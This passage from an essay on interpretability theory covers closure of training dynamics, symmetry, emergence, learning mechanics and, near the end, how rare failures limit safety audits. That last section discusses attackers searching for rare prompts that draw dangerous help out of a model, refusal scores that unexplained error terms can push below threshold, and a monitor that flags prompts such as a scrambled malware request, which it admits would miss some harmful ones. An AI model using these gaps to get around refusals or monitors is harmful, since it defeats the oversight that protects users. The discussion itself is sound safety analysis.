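### Where exact closure comes from

In the cases with exact closure, theorists either knew what the network would learn or assumed that some transformation leaves the data unchanged. Hopfield built the weights from the stored patterns, so neurons can affect one another only through the overlaps. Saad and Solla's random inputs have no preferred direction, so only the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them matter. Muşat and colleagues' proof also relies on rotations that leave the data unchanged. The magnet's law relies on a symmetry too, because it treats all spins as identical.

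The same kind of argument works for at least one other task. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer learns to make a prediction for a new item from the most similar examples in its prompt. If its weights start at zero, they stay in a two-dimensional space throughout training.

Symmetry may be hard to do without. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, study surfaces in the space of weights that training cannot leave, whatever the data and the loss. One of their examples is a network with two neurons,

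f(x) = a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x).

If two neurons in the same hidden layer start with the same weights, every training example changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal and act as a single neuron. This happens because swapping the neurons doesn't change the network's output. The weight settings where the two neurons are equal form a surface that training never leaves. Zhao and colleagues prove that in typical networks with one hidden layer, every such surface comes from a symmetry of the architecture.

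Training stays in the 19-dimensional space of the induction task only if the data have the right symmetry, so the space is not a surface of this kind. In the networks the theorem covers, any further restriction on the weights must likewise come from the particular data or loss. The theorem does not apply to averages such as the 15 in the 240-neuron network, which can form a closed system while the individual weights move freely.

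### Closure with a known error

Natural data have few exact symmetries, so these methods may extend to language models only through approximate closure. A common obstacle to closure is that each average's rate of change depends on a more complicated average. Suppose every weight in a network follows dw/dt = −w². The rate of change of the average of w then depends on the average of w², whose rate of change depends on the average of w³, and so on without end.

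*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes an infinite hierarchy of this kind in a family of attention-based models. In one solvable example, no finite set of equations can reproduce every possible course of training, but the error from cutting the hierarchy off at some level shrinks exponentially as more levels are included. Under an additional assumption, the same error bound holds however long training lasts.

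*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) stops a similar hierarchy at four order parameters and replaces each more complicated quantity with the closest combination of simpler ones. Exact closure may therefore be too strict a standard for large networks. An approximate closure with a small, known error would be almost as useful, but none of the work on dictionary features provides one.

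How researchers choose variables may also help explain why closure is rare. Sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and the averages behind the Assistant Axis do not select for variables that predict their own future values. Transcoders come closer, because they are trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

For complex physical systems such as molecules, closure can guide the choice of collective variables. *On finding optimal collective variables for complex systems* (2024) defines the best variables as those whose reduced dynamics differ least from the full dynamics, and estimates the resulting error in transition rates, such as how often a molecule switches from one shape to another. A similar search through a language model's activations would be a direct way to look for closed features.

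### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Such a search can succeed only if a compact description exists, and Krakauer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one always does. They were responding to claims that language models have emergent abilities, which often means abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

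Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in performance is not enough to show emergence. There must also be coarse variables that predict the behavior and screen off the weights and activations. They point out that a program can start working suddenly when someone adds its last missing part, without anything having emerged. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that many reported jumps result partly from the choice of metric or from mixing different tasks.

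The induction head fits this argument well. Its sudden drop in loss resembles the completion of a program, because the circuit works only when all three of its parts work. Three numbers predict its training, which is better evidence for emergence than the sudden drop.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something new. For example, silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage when squeezed. Knowledge-in emergence occurs in systems that learn or evolve, such as brains, economies and language models. These systems absorb structured information from a complicated environment, and learning adjusts each part individually.

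Knowledge-in systems can still have good coarse variables. Krakauer and colleagues' examples include flocks of birds and memory networks like Hopfield's. But they warn of an extreme case in which training gives a model an internal counterpart for every detail of the world described in its data. Such a model would neither form nor need a compact internal theory. The more information about the world language already contains, the more plausible this extreme case is for language models.

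The same network trained on modular addition can replace memorized answers with a compact algorithm and go back to memorizing when the dataset shrinks. A network that learns from data can therefore still have a compact description, at least if the task has a compact rule.

Many facts have no such rule. For example, nothing about the name "Alan" implies "Turing". The theory of Musat and colleagues covers all memorized pairs with a single number, δ, but the theorist has to supply the list of pairs. One number is enough only because the theory treats the pairs as interchangeable. If 10,000 pairs occurred at different rates, the theory might need 10,000 numbers.

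The number of variables needed also depends on the question. A Hopfield network at full capacity has about one overlap for every seven neurons. Predicting which memory the network will reach from an arbitrary starting state could require all of these overlaps, but three numbers are enough to predict how accurately it recalls a given memory.

Language models seem closest to the extreme case when researchers try to list everything the models represent. Even 30 million features miss part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, though some of this complexity may come from the method.

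Krakauer and colleagues discuss one possible counterexample, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, which suggests a compact internal model. But another study described this model as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the representation caused the network's predictions.

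The warning therefore applies most to a compact theory of everything a language model has learned, and less to theories of particular behaviors, especially those that work the same way regardless of content, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

### Learning mechanics and interpretability

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about a theory, which they call learning mechanics, but they expect most of its variables to be coarse statistics. It would describe training mathematically, predict quantities such as the loss, and prioritize average-case accuracy over worst-case guarantees. Their analogy with physics and biology has a third level, psychology, for the study of a model's personality and goals. In Imbue's interview *learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon says the theory is less about the meaning of what models compute and more about how they train.

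This approach has, for example, made it easier to choose a learning rate for large models. In a standard transformer setup, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that networks of any width keep learning features. The best base learning rate, before rescaling, then stays almost constant as width changes, so engineers can find it with a small model and reuse it in a large one without knowing which features either model learns.

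*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that people already knew. The reviewer accepts the learning-rate result as an exception but thinks toy models could have produced it. The reviewer also objects that the theory is not meant to explain the algorithm in any particular network, and so could not be used to audit one rigorously. Kernel statistics support this objection, because a network that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background can have kernels with the same trace and effective rank.

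If physics and biology divide the work this way, neither field would automatically produce an effective theory of features, because learning mechanics would have few features and interpretability would have few laws. Some work can combine the two. The theory of induction heads, for example, derives its three numbers from the equations of training, and each number describes part of a circuit.

A more general theory of this kind needs the missing definition of a feature because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, learned directions are not a unique way to break down a model's activity. Two laboratories might test the same proposed law, one with a small dictionary and the other with a large one. If their results differ, they cannot tell whether the law failed or they measured different variables.

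Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will help define a feature. Such a theory could also show when the usual assumptions of interpretability hold, namely that features are directions, that features and circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that few of them matter for any one input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. As a small example, Tian's theory of modular addition defines a feature as a peak of an energy function, so the definition doesn't depend on a dictionary.

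Musat and colleagues used their theory to search for circuits. They trained deep attention-only transformers on a task with two lookups, where the result of the first determines the second. They then kept only the parts of the trained weights that lie along the theory's directions and removed any directions that did not affect performance. This recovered the circuits, along with a few extra directions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A method that treats each attention head as a single unit would have missed these extra directions.

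This method works because the theorists know the symmetries of the task, which raises the question of how much of the explanation lies in the data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that learning theory is already sophisticated, so its failure to explain the best language models suggests that researchers need a better theory of data. The reviewer replies that generalization also depends on the network and how it trains. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers the data, the network and its training, and modular addition supports this approach. The Fourier frequencies come from the structure of the task, but the type of attention helps determine whether the network uses them in a clock or a pizza circuit.

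If different models learned the same features, it would be easier to extend a theory from small networks to large ones. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different architectures and training data learn similar representations, and that the similarity grows as models improve. But they acknowledge that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### Rare failures

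The average-case accuracy that learning mechanics aims for may not be enough for safety. The commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* who objected to averaged variables expects safety failures will often come from narrow exploits and unusual correlations, not from one number drifting past a threshold. The commenter also thinks a variable is valuable only if people can steer it predictably and with little effort.

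The essay replies that a general principle can be a useful guide without being precise. For example, the law that rules out perpetual motion machines is useful even though it doesn't tell an engineer which part of a machine will break. The essay also agrees that features and circuits are useful.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on one prompt in a million. A test of 10,000 random prompts then has a 99% chance of finding no failures. But an attacker looks for prompts that work, so their rarity in ordinary use provides little protection.

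Materials present a similar problem. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* notes that very different substances behave like gases, whereas a solid's strength can depend on the details of the sample. It is almost impossible to tell from a steel beam's average density whether it has a crack. Inspectors look for cracks because they are a better predictor of whether the beam will break.

Researchers can likewise choose variables for the failure that concerns them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured their reward model's accuracy on sensitive requests separately, which is how they noticed the harmful side effect of retraining it. Position on the Assistant Axis does not distinguish an angel from a demon, so a theory of harm would need at least one other variable.

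Choosing variables this way requires knowing what kind of failure to look for. A chemist usually knows which two shapes of a molecule matter, but an auditor may not know what would trigger dangerous behavior in a model. To cover unknown triggers, a theory has to put an upper bound on how much the discarded details can change the model's behavior, as in the guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues propose.

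For example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever a score is above 1, and the features in the theory contribute 1.4 to that score. If everything else can lower the score by at most 0.3, the model will refuse every prompt with these feature values. If everything else usually lowers it by 0.01 but can lower it by 0.5, the theory will look very accurate in tests but can't guarantee a refusal, because the score could fall to 0.9.

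No existing error bound of this kind covers a large language model. The bounds of Wang and colleagues and of *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* apply to the training of simplified networks, not to how a trained model responds to an unusual prompt. In a large model, the discarded part may also be so big that even a correct bound would be too loose to use.

Until better bounds exist, auditors could at least measure how much of each response the features leave unexplained. A monitor could flag prompts where error terms dominate, like the scrambled request for malicious software. But it would miss prompts where a small unexplained part is enough to cause harm.
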